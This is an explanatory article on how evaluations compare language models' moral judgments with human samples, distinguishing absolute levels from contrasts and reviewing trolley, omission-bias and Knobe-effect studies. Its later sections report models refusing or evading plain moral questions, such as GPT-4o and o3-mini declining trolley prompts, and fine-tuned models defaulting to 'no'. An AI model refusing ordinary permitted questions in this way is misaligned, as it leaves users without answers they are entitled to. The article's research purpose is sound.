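# Contrasts and absolute levels in evaluations of language models' moral judgments

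## What contrasts and levels are, and why the human sample affects them differently

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Psychologists and computer scientists give the same moral problems to models and to people and compare the answers. Some want to know whether a model could replace human participants in experiments. Others care because people already ask chatbots for moral advice. Either way, the result of the comparison depends on the people as well as the model.

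How much the choice of human sample matters also depends on what the researchers compare. They can look at the answer to a single case (the level), or at how much the answer changes when one feature of the case changes (the contrast). Asking a different group of people can change the level a good deal but barely change the contrast. This matters because the human answers in this literature often come from paid online workers or website visitors, while researchers tend to draw conclusions about "humans".

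### The switch and footbridge cases

The standard illustration is the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track beside a large man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but people approve of flipping the switch much more than pushing the man.

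In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website about the cases. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case.

Each of those percentages is a **level**, the answer to a single case, expressed as a percentage, a mean rating or a majority label. The 30-point gap between them is a **contrast**, the difference between the answers to two versions of a case that differ in one feature.

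Switch and footbridge differ in two ways. In footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five, while in switch the death is a side effect. Footbridge also involves **personal force**, which means that the agent harms the victim with their own muscular force, in this case by pushing. Awad and colleagues therefore included a third case, the loop, in which the side track curves back toward the five and only the one person's body stops the trolley. Nobody pushes anyone in this case, and 72% chose to sacrifice the one person. About 9 of the 30 points therefore correspond to the change from side effect to means, and 21 to the addition of pushing. The split is rough because many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended or merely foreseen.

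Evaluations of models use both contrasts and levels, sometimes in the same paper. *A moral Turing test* uses the contrast between footbridge and switch dilemmas. Thirty people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered dilemmas of both types, and the models reproduced the human preference for the impersonal kind. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports both kinds of finding. Models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, which is a claim about levels. The paper also reports a contrast between two wordings of a question. Most models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice flipped when the wording did, and people showed no such bias.

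### Who the people are

The **reference sample** is the group of people whose answers a model is compared with. The cheapest kind is a **convenience sample**, people recruited because they are easy to reach. For years that meant workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace that opened in 2005 and paid them a few cents for small tasks, including surveys. Amazon has announced that it will close the service on 30 September 2026, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). The article also cites a 2023 study in which as many as 46% of MTurk workers used AI models to complete their tasks. This is a problem for this literature because a human reference that is partly model output will make models look more human than they are.

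Prolific, a rival platform, recruits people for research. Other studies rely on volunteers who find them on their own, as visitors to the Moral Machine did. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in its optional questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and secular. Small academic samples can be just as unrepresentative. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 132 people as its human reference, 71% of them under 35 and 86% with a European cultural background, and advises caution about generalizing to other cultures.

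A **quota sample** is an opt-in sample filled to match a population on a few traits. When papers about models call a sample "representative", they often mean this. Prolific sells a "representative sample" for the United States and the United Kingdom whose standard version matches the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 cells, so the minimum order of 300 people averages six per cell. Places in each cell go mainly to whoever comes first. Prolific acknowledges that everyone in the sample is a Prolific user and that the quotas do not cover education or socio-economic status.

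Cheung and colleagues call their 285 participants a "representative U.S. sample", and a listing for their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), names Prolific as the platform. If they used Prolific's standard representative sample, it had quotas for three traits and could still differ from the U.S. population on others. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* describes a 2024 Prolific sample that closely matched the census on age and sex but was more educated and more liberal than a nationally representative sample collected alongside it.

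A **probability sample** is drawn at random from a list covering the population, so that each member has a known chance of selection. American survey firms typically start from the Postal Service's list of addresses and write to a random selection of households. This gives each address a known chance of selection, but nobody knows the chance that a person who gets the letter will agree to join.

Probability-based panels take more work to recruit, but they are more accurate than opt-in samples. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind, with about 5,000 American adults in each, on 28 facts for which good government figures exist. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the probability-based panels, even though the opt-in samples had quotas on age, gender,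 race, ethnicity and education and Pew weighted all six samples in the same way. None of the 28 facts is a moral judgment, so these errors are only indirect evidence about answers to trolley cases. Still, they are a reason not to assume that quotas and weights will correct a percentage from an opt-in sample.

### The algebra of a sample shift

Write h(c) for the average human answer in condition c, with c = 1 for the switch case and c = 0 for the footbridge case. Now replace the crowdworkers with a national sample. The answer in each condition moves by some amount d(c), the **sample shift**:

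new level = h(c) + d(c)

new contrast = [h(1) + d(1)] − [h(0) + d(0)] = [h(1) − h(0)] + [d(1) − d(0)]

Changing the human sample can shift the responses in each condition. A level changes by the full shift in its condition, while a contrast changes only by the difference between the shifts in its two conditions, so any shift common to both cancels. For example, if national respondents are a bit stricter about killing, and equally so whatever the method, the levels fall but the contrast doesn't change.

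The numbers in this table are invented, including the model's:

| | Switch | Footbridge | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| National sample | 72% | 29% | 43 points |
| Sample shift | −8 points | −6 points | −2 points |
| A model | 76% | 32% | 44 points |

The human levels differ by 8 and 6 points between the two samples, and the contrast differs by 2. In both cases, the model looks stricter than the crowdworkers and more permissive than the national sample. Its contrast is within a point of the human contrast in either sample.

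Real data give some reason to expect this pattern, since levels of endorsement in different trolley cases tend to rise and fall together. Awad and colleagues cite a survey with large random samples in which Chinese participants endorsed sacrifice less than Americans and Russians did in all three cases. Several other studies looked for cultural differences in the switch–footbridge contrast and did not find them, though this is only weak evidence that none exist. In the Moral Machine data, people endorsed sacrifice more in countries where it is easier to form new relationships, with correlations of 0.67 for switch, 0.56 for loop and 0.64 for footbridge.

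Contrasts are more stable than levels only when a change of sample shifts both levels in the same direction by similar amounts. Suppose instead that the new sample approves of the switch 5 points less and of the push 5 points more. Each level moves by 5 points, and the contrast moves by 10.

A contrast removes bias shared by the two levels, but it has more random error than either level alone. If a different group of 300 people answers each case, the standard errors on 80% and 35% are about 2.3 and 2.8 points, and the standard error on their difference is about 3.6 points.

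### What breaks the cancellation

The first culprit is **effect heterogeneity**, variation in the size of a contrast between kinds of people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the switch–footbridge contrast is 50 points among religious people and 40 among everyone else. A sample that is 30% religious gives 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 40 = 43 points. A sample that is 60% religious gives 46. In general, for a trait that splits people into two groups,

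change in contrast = (change in the trait's share) × (difference between the two groups' contrasts)

A trait distorts a contrast only if the samples differ on the trait and the contrast varies with it. Crowdworkers may be far less religious than the country as a whole, but this doesn't distort a contrast that religious and secular people show equally. Even a trait that the contrast depends on heavily causes no distortion if the samples match on it.

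Some contrasts look more exposed to this than others. Awad and colleagues found that the small gap between switch and loop settled toward a common value across countries as national samples grew, as expected if the differences were noise. The gap between loop and footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more between the countries with bigger samples. They take this as a sign of strong cultural influence on the footbridge case. This much variation between cultures is a reason not to assume that the contrast is constant across a population, although differences between countries are not the same as differences between groups within one.

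Careless respondents are a special case because their contrast is zero, so they shrink the sample's contrast without reversing it. In Pew's opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. If 8% of a crowdworker sample said "yes, acceptable" to everything and the rest approved at rates of 80% and 35%, the recorded levels would be 81.6% and 40.2%, and the contrast would shrink from 45 points to 41.4.

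The cancellation also fails near the ends of the scale. If 97% of crowdworkers condemn an act, the rate in a harsher population can be at most 3 points higher. The limit can also change a contrast. If crowdworkers' approval rates in two hypothetical cases are 95% and 50%, and the national sample is stricter by 0.5 in both cases on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of approving, which has no ceiling or floor), the national rates are about 92% and 38%. The contrast grows from 45 points to about 54, although the log-odds gap is unchanged. Rating scales have the same problem when average answers are close to the top or bottom.

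### Average marginal component effects

Some experiments vary many features at once. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two options whose attributes the computer sets at random. The usual summary is the **average marginal component effect** (AMCE), which comes from Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. It is the average change in the probability of an answer when one attribute of a case changes, averaged over its other attributes. In the simplest design, where the computer draws each attribute independently, a difference in means estimates it:

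AMCE = (share chosen among options with value 1) − (share chosen among options with value 0)

The other attributes need no adjustment, because random assignment gives them the same mix on both sides.

Comparisons of models with human responses to the Moral Machine's main game, about whom a self-driving car should spare, use contrasts. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* uses average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for nine attributes. A positive value for species means a preference for sparing humans over pets, and a negative value for age means a preference for sparing the elderly over the young.

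An AMCE is a contrast in form, but it behaves differently when respondents must choose between two sides. If every dilemma pits humans against pets, the share of humans spared and the share of pets spared must add up to 100%. A change of sample therefore shifts the two shares by equal and opposite amounts, d(0) = −d(1), and shifts the AMCE by twice as much. When 75% of choices spare the humans, the AMCE is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If a new sample spares them 70% of the time, it is 0.40. This design cannot measure general strictness about killing, so there is no common shift to cancel. The AMCE here is the share of choices that spare humans, doubled, minus 1. How far it moves depends on how much the preference varies between kinds of people and on how differently the samples are made up.

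### Correlations lie in between

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts that Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with human ratings. One natural summary of such data is a correlation across items, which is neither a level nor a contrast.

Suppose people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. A model that rates them 3, 5 and 7 correlates perfectly with people but misses every level by a point. Adding a constant to all the human ratings, as a uniformly more lenient sample would, doesn't change the correlation, so in that respect it behaves like a contrast. But the correlation is still calculated from the levels of many unrelated items that differ in many ways, and a shift that affects some items more than others can change it. It can also be high because everybody rates murder as worse than queue-jumping,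 even if the model's ratings don't respond to the one feature a psychologist cares about. Nor does it detect compression. A model that answers 3.5, 4 and 4.5 also correlates perfectly with 2, 4 and 6, although the differences between its ratings are a quarter of the human size.

### Existence, direction and size

"The model shows the same effect as people" can mean that both show some contrast, that the two contrasts point the same way, or that they are equally large. Contrasts can point the same way without being equally large. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) found that the models he tested broadly shared people's preferences, such as sparing humans over pets, but differed considerably from people in how strong the preferences were.

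Changing the human sample threatens claims about the size of a contrast more than claims about its direction. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman distinguish generalizing an effect's sign from generalizing its magnitude, and note that magnitude needs stronger assumptions. In the sample-shift algebra, a human contrast keeps its direction unless d(1) − d(0) is large enough to cancel it. The invented 45-point contrast would have to shrink by all 45 points in the national sample. But a claim that a model's contrast is 5 points larger than people's fails if the human contrast grows by 5 points.

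The weakest claim about a contrast is that it exists, but even that can be hard to establish when the contrast is small. In one project that Awad and colleagues review, people significantly preferred acting in the switch case to acting in the loop case in only 11 of 19 countries. In two countries the difference was in the opposite direction but not significant, with a median of 39 people per case. An average near zero can also hide two groups with opposite contrasts, in which case the direction reported depends on the proportion of each group in the sample.

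## Tests of whether a model shows the same moral effects as people

Psychologists have found many features of a case that change people's moral judgments. Researchers can test a model by changing one of these features and seeing whether its answers move in the same direction as people's. The result is a contrast, so it should depend less on who the human respondents were than an absolute level would. But the test works only if a study changes one feature at a time, and some of the best-known studies change more than one.

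### Comparing different stories

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked language models and people whether the protagonist's conduct was morally permissible. For the human comparison, 25 people answered yes or no to each story. They came from a convenience sample on Prolific, limited to people who lived in the US or the UK and spoke English as their first language. The newest models tested were the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so the results are dated, but the design is still useful because it compares both levels and contrasts.

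To compare absolute levels, the researchers sorted the stories by the share of people who answered "yes". They labeled 23 stories "yes" (above 60%), 10 "no" (below 40%) and 29 "ambiguous" (anything between). They then sorted the models' answers in the same way and counted matches. GPT-4 had the highest match rate, at 41.9%. ChatGPT matched on 40.3%, Anthropic's Claude v1 on 37.1%, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 20.2%.

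These scores are hard to interpret. A program that answered "ambiguous" every time would match on 29 of 62 stories, or 46.8%, and beat GPT-4. The researchers took one answer per story from the chat models, because the models gave the same answer every time when tested ten times on a few stories. A chat model could therefore match an ambiguous story only by answering "not sure", and one that never did so could score at most 53%. GPT-4 looked better on the stories where people leaned clearly one way, scoring 0.74 on a measure of how well a model's answers separate the "yes" stories from the "no" stories, where 0.5 is chance.

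The human labels also depend on who is sampled. If half of a population would say yes to a story, a sample of 25 people will still produce a "yes" or "no" label 23% of the time. A story to which 58% say yes is labeled "ambiguous", but a slightly more permissive sample would make it a "yes". The agreement score can therefore change with the sample, at least for stories near the cutoffs. It also changes with the prompt. When Nie and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 different personas, its agreement ranged from 18.5% to 37.1%.

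For the contrasts, the researchers estimated AMCEs for five factors that earlier research had linked to people's judgments.

| Factor | What the stories vary | Usual human tendency | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Agent harms the victim directly, or through a device | Direct harm is less permissible | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people |
| Causal role | Harm is a means, or a side effect | Side effects are more permissible | No model clearly favored side effects |
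| Evitability | Harm was avoidable, or would have happened anyway | Inevitable harm is more permissible | Strongest in ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 |
| Beneficence | Agent benefits too, or only others do | People favor actions that also save themselves | ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |
| Locus of intervention | Agent acts on the threat, or on the potential victims | People prefer acting on the threat | GPT-4 leaned that way, but not clearly |

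So even the two models that matched people on personal force differed from them on at least one other factor. The effect of personal force in people is well established, and *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a replication in 45 countries.

These AMCEs compare different stories, without the random assignment that balances the other attributes in an ordinary conjoint experiment. Psychologists wrote the stories for other purposes, so those with personal force can differ from those without it in many other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the personal-force stories use the victim as a means, compared with 30% of the others. Suppose also that using someone as a means lowers approval by 20 points and that personal force has no effect. The personal-force stories would still get 0.5 × 20 = 10 points less approval, and all 10 points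 would appear in the AMCE as an effect of personal force.

Features outside the five factors can also affect judgments. One dilemma asks whether it is permissible to kill five children of a particular race in an orphanage to save hundreds of other people during the Second World War. People overwhelmingly say it is not, probably partly because of the victims' race and age, neither of which is among the five factors.

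Nie and colleagues argue that the factors should be close to random because the stories come from many papers with different theories, but they acknowledge that their selection of stories may have biased the estimates. Their argument is weaker for the moral dilemmas, which come from only four papers, than for the study's separate stories about causation.

People and models read the same stories, so the confound affects both sides of the comparison. If a model's AMCE for personal force differs from the human one, the model must have responded differently from people to at least some of the stories, but personal force may not be the reason. A model that ignores force could also appear to match people if it responds to something correlated with force.

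The finding on side effects needs similar care. It rests on a single answer per story from each chat model, and Nie and colleagues treat any AMCE whose interval includes zero as inconclusive, so "no clear preference" doesn't mean that the models ignore the distinction. However, after reading a small number of the models' explanations, the researchers concluded that Claude v1, ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed to follow fixed principles and choose the same action whatever the circumstances, which would give a contrast of zero on every factor.

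### Changing one factor within a story

A cleaner design keeps the story the same and changes one factor. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used this design for their OffTheRails benchmark in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They wrote a template of causes and effects, had GPT-4 fill in the details, and combined the pieces into stories.

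In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive the community of a popular recreational space. Versions of the scenario differ in whether the loss is a means of improving the park or a side effect, whether it would happen anyway because of a city mandate, and whether Noor renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing it. These three factors give eight versions of each scenario, so the full benchmark of 50 scenarios has 400 items.

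The human ratings again came from a convenience sample on Prolific. One hundred people rated items from 10 of the scenarios on how permissible the conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm. Each person saw every combination of the three factors twice, in randomly chosen scenarios, so each item received 20 ratings. The scenarios involved only mild harms because severe harms had obscured other effects in earlier work.

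The table gives the human contrasts in points on the rating scale, with 95% credible intervals.

| Contrast | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 [−0.16, −0.03] | 0.19 [0.11, 0.27] |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 [−0.31, −0.18] | 0.33 [0.25, 0.41] |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 [0.02, 0.15] | 0.03 [−0.06, 0.11] |

As Fränken and colleagues predicted, people found harm less permissible when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. They also predicted that people would find harmful acts less permissible than harmful omissions, but they report that this factor had no credible effect. Their interval for permissibility doesn't support that description, because it runs from 0.02 to 0.15 and so excludes zero. Participants rated harmful acts as slightly *more* permissible than harmful omissions, the opposite of the prediction.

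The reversal may come from the way the stories present omissions. When Noor acts, she does the harm herself. When she doesn't act, a colleague does the harm and Noor fails to intervene. So even within one story, the comparison changes the number of people involved as well as whether Noor does the harm or allows it. Fränken and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their results differ from earlier work, in which the agent usually fails to interfere with the course of nature.

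GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 rated the same 80 items. Both judged harm less permissible when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable, and neither clearly distinguished acts from omissions. On the paper's reading, the models match people on all three factors. If the interval in the table is right, they match on only the first two, because people show a small effect of acts versus omissions that the models don't clearly share.

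GPT-4 had a clear preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means in OffTheRails but not in MoCa, even though both studies used the same June 2023 version of the model. Differences in the studies' design could explain this. OffTheRails collected 20 ratings per item from GPT-4 instead of one yes-or-no answer, and its comparisons weren't confounded by differences between unrelated stories.

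Another explanation is that GPT-4 may have responded to the phrase "as a means to" more than to the causal structure. The Noor story introduces the harm with this phrase, which makes the factor under test nearly explicit, and GPT-4 had written the story's details itself. When it generated the means and side-effect versions together, it did not reliably keep the two apart, so Fränken and colleagues had to request them separately. A version of the test without the phrase could help to settle this.

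Whichever explanation is right, the human contrasts here are small. A contrast of −0.09 could disappear in a national sample without a large difference between the two populations. The contrast for avoidable harm is larger, so it would take a bigger difference to erase it.

### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

*A moral Turing test* again compares different stories, using 60 scenarios from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. These were divided into personal dilemmas (such as footbridge), impersonal dilemmas (such as switch) and choices with no moral stakes. The 30 human respondents came from Prolific, 87% of them in the UK and the rest in the US. Two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, answered each scenario 30 times.

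Both models shared the human preference for the impersonal kind, but the standardized difference (Cohen's d) was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003. These values show the direction of the contrast in all three cases but little about its relative size, because Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ in the human data and how much answers vary between runs in a model's data, where the variation can be very small. The same gap of 10 percentage points gives a d of 0.69 if the standard deviation is 14.5 points and a d of about 12 if it is 0.83 points.

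The study's claim about levels reversed between the preprint and the published version, although the contrast stayed the same. The preprint, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), reports the same three values of d. It also describes the models as having much stronger utilitarian preferences than people in personal dilemmas, meaning that the models were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a larger number. The version published in 2026 reports that the models were no more utilitarian than people, and that text-davinci-003 was less so in personal dilemmas.

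People also become more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many when they discuss a dilemma in a group. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used similar dilemmas to test for this effect in six newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In one condition, a model working alone rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. In the other, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

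Discussion raised the ratings in personal dilemmas, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (an estimated log-odds coefficient of 0.594). Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. All six models showed the increase in personal dilemmas, although for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

Keshmirian and colleagues compared these results with published experiments on people and did not recruit a new sample to measure the effect, so the comparison supports a claim about the effect's direction. There is also evidence that people and models shift for different reasons. In the human research the paper cites, groups shifted because they became more sensitive to consequences. The models' shifts came with either less sensitivity to moral norms or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people, depending on the model. When the reasons differ, a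 match on one set of dilemmas is a poor guide to whether models and people will match on another.

### Side effects and intention

People's moral views also affect what they think an agent intended. In the standard example, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people about a company chairman whose decision had a side effect. When the side effect was harmful, 82% thought the chairman had brought it about intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. This 59-point contrast is known as the Knobe effect.

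Such vignettes are convenient for testing models because psychologists have already written matched versions. Fränken and colleagues group MoCa with *Exploring the psychology of GPT-4's moral and legal reasoning* (Almeida and colleagues, 2023) as work that takes controlled cases from psychology instead of collecting stories from the internet.

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) included an early test for the Knobe effect. It gave GPT-3.5 the version of the case from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology. One question asked for a rating of praise on a seven-point scale. The model gave the highest rating in 516 of 520 runs with the helpful side effect, and in every run with the harmful one. With so little variation, the researchers couldn't use the analysis they had preregistered. This result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 treats the two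 cases alike, because ratings at the top of the scale could hide a difference between them.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, had more success with three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They used 80 scenarios, half with harmful and half with helpful side effects. In one, Bill releases a gadget to make a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The researchers ran each model 283 times so that they could compare the distribution of its ratings with those of 283 people from an earlier study. They note that the runs do not simulate 283 people.

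The study compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each model. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text, while a fine-tuned one has had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The pretrained models gave largely overlapping intentionality ratings to harmful and helpful side effects. After fine-tuning, all three models rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. The gap was significantly larger than before in each model, and it was largest in Gemma.

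Raimondi and colleagues also traced the effect inside the models. They ran a scenario through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, then replaced the fine-tuned version's internal activity at one layer with the pretrained version's. Doing this at a critical layer was enough to remove the effect.

These models may acquire a human moral bias during fine-tuning rather than from the human text used in pretraining. Another possible explanation is that pretrained models are often bad at following instructions. A model that can't follow the instruction to rate intention from 0 to 10 will show little contrast, whatever it has learned about harm. Copying its activity into the fine-tuned model could then remove the effect by disrupting the task. Testing whether the pretrained models can rate intention sensibly in non-moral cases would help distinguish between these explanations.

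### The same contrast at very different levels

The trolley problem provides the clearest case of models that share a contrast but not a level. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. They sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times. In each prompt, they named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and requested a yes or no along with the number of deaths.

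GPT-4o said yes to the switch 41.5% of the time and never said yes to the push. o1-mini said yes to the switch 99.2% of the time and to the push 40.1%. Both models favored the switch over the push, as people do, but o1-mini's rates were higher by 58 points for the switch and 40 points for the push. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become more utilitarian, a claim about levels that the contrast between switch and push could not have shown on its own.

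Some responses, however, were neither yes nor no. In the footbridge case, o1-mini refused to answer 33.1% of the time, and in the switch case, GPT-4o avoided a clear answer 26.1% of the time. The size of each contrast depends on how these responses are handled. The following percentages come from the published counts.

| Responses counted | Model | Switch: yes | Footbridge: yes | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
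| All | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5 points |
| All | o1-mini | 99.2% | 40.1% | 59.1 points |
| All except refusals | GPT-4o | 42.2% | 0% | 42.2 points |
| All except refusals | o1-mini | 99.3% | 59.9% | 39.4 points |
| Only yes or no | GPT-4o | 57.5% | 0% | 57.5 points |
| Only yes or no | o1-mini | 100% | 67.4% | 32.6 points |

o1-mini shows the larger contrast when all responses are counted. GPT-4o's contrast is slightly larger when refusals are excluded, and much larger when evasive answers are excluded too. The direction of the contrast is the same in every row.

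Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study in March 2026 with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o3. He also varied the prompt. One variant described the scenario instead of naming it, one replaced "Should I" with a question about whether the act was "morally permissible", and one swapped the order of "Yes" and "No". This table shows the share of yes answers for the original prompt and the described scenario. Each percentage is based on 100 requests.

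| Model | Prompt | Switch | Footbridge | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 14% | 0% | 14 points |
| GPT-4o | Described | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | 100% | 7% | 93 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Described | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| o3-mini | Original | 100% | 2% | 98 points |
| o3-mini | Described | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| o3 | Original | 86% | 5% | 81 points |
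| o3 | Described | 94% | 43% | 51 points |

On switch, the difference between the two kinds of model mostly disappeared once the prompt described the case. Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low yes rate on the original prompt to safety behavior triggered by the "Should I" wording, since 69% of its responses to that prompt were refusals or gave no clear answer. Refusals also affected the reasoning models on footbridge, where o3-mini refused the original prompt 86% of the time. A yes rate that counts refusals as disapproval is a bad measure of how a model would answer if it didn't refuse.

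Across four models and four prompts, the yes rate was higher for the switch than for the push in all 16 comparisons, but the size of the contrast varied widely. GPT-4o's contrast went from 14 points to 100 with a change of wording. When the prompt asked about permissibility, GPT-4o-mini approved the switch 100% of the time and the push 92% of the time, a contrast of 8 points. Even that figure is suspect, because GPT-4o-mini kept answering "Yes" on the switch case when Himmelreich reversed what "Yes" and "No" meant.

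GPT-4o's answers also changed over time, even with the same model version and prompt. Its yes rate on switch was 41.5% in the original study, 30.3% on March 5, 2026, and 14% on March 14. Himmelreich suspects that changes in the software around the model caused the drop. The yes rate on footbridge was already at or near zero, so the contrast between the two cases shrank as the rate on switch fell.

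Neither study recruited people. Pfeffer and colleagues note that GPT-4o's answers to the switch case resemble those in human surveys, but the resemblance depends on the survey. Among Awad and colleagues' Moral Machine visitors, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in switch and 51% in footbridge. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a sample of younger and older adults judged the sacrifice appropriate 64.6% of the time in switch and 26.9% in footbridge, before they saw any arguments from a model. On switch, o1-mini's original 99.2% is closer than GPT-4o's 41.5% to the Moral Machine figure, while GPT-4o's is closer to the figure from the other sample.

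The two human samples may differ partly because Moral Machine participants were asked what to do, while participants in the other study rated appropriateness on a six-point scale. Still, the human levels differ by about 16 and 24 points between the samples, while the contrasts (30 and 38 points) differ by about 8. Both groups of people favored the switch over the push, and so did every model in the two trolley studies.

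## Tests of whether a model's moral effects are larger or smaller than people's

A model can show the same moral effect as people and still show far more or far less of it. When the effect is larger in the model, researchers often say that the model amplifies a human bias. This is a comparison of two contrasts:

amplification = (model's contrast) − (human contrast)

The human contrast therefore has to be right in size as well as direction. If a national sample replaces the crowdworkers, the sample-shift algebra gives:

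new amplification = old amplification − [d(1) − d(0)]

A modest change in the human contrast can mean that the model's effect is no longer larger than people's, even if the human effect keeps its direction. The human contrast is also subject to random error. With 300 people per case, its 95% interval extends about 7 points on each side, and running the model more often does not narrow it.

The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. If a change in the case moves people's approval from 50% to 70% and a model's from 90% to 98%, the model's contrast is smaller in percentage points (8 against 20) but twice as large in log-odds (1.69 against 0.85).

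### Omission bias

The best-known amplification claim comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder, and it concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. To measure it, researchers need two versions of a case in which the same outcome follows from action in one and from inaction in the other. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give an example about a badly injured deer. In one version a friend will kill the deer if the agent says so, and in the other the friend will kill it unless the agent steps in. Someone who cares only about the deer's fate answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Someone who prefers to stay out of it answers "no" to both. Across many answers, the contrast is:

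omission contrast = (share choosing an outcome that follows from inaction) − (share choosing it when it requires action)

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models, which either advised someone or emulated a participant. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the benefits of an act conflicted with a moral rule. The models endorsed inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a rule.

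404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports some effect sizes but doesn't tie them all to particular studies. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required only inaction. The contrast is about 49 points in the models and close to zero in people. A national sample would have to show a very large omission effect to close that gap. "Amplified" is a loose word for this result, since people showed almost no bias in these dilemmas.

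The same figures complicate the paper's other main finding, that models are more altruistic than people. That finding compares levels and comes from the nine remaining dilemmas in the first study, such as whether to save water in a drought. If the 404 Media figures are typical of those dilemmas, and inaction is the altruistic choice in half of them, models would choose altruism about 75% of the time and people about 50%. The entire 25-point difference would come from cases in which altruism means doing nothing, so a set of dilemmas in which it always required action would show no difference.

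Later work suggests the size of the omission contrast varies widely between models. Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 paired scenarios and reported how often each model chose inaction in both versions (the omission bias rate) or action in both (the action bias rate). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the omission contrast.

| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Omission contrast |
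|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 54 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 44 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 43 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 25 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 15 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 6 points |
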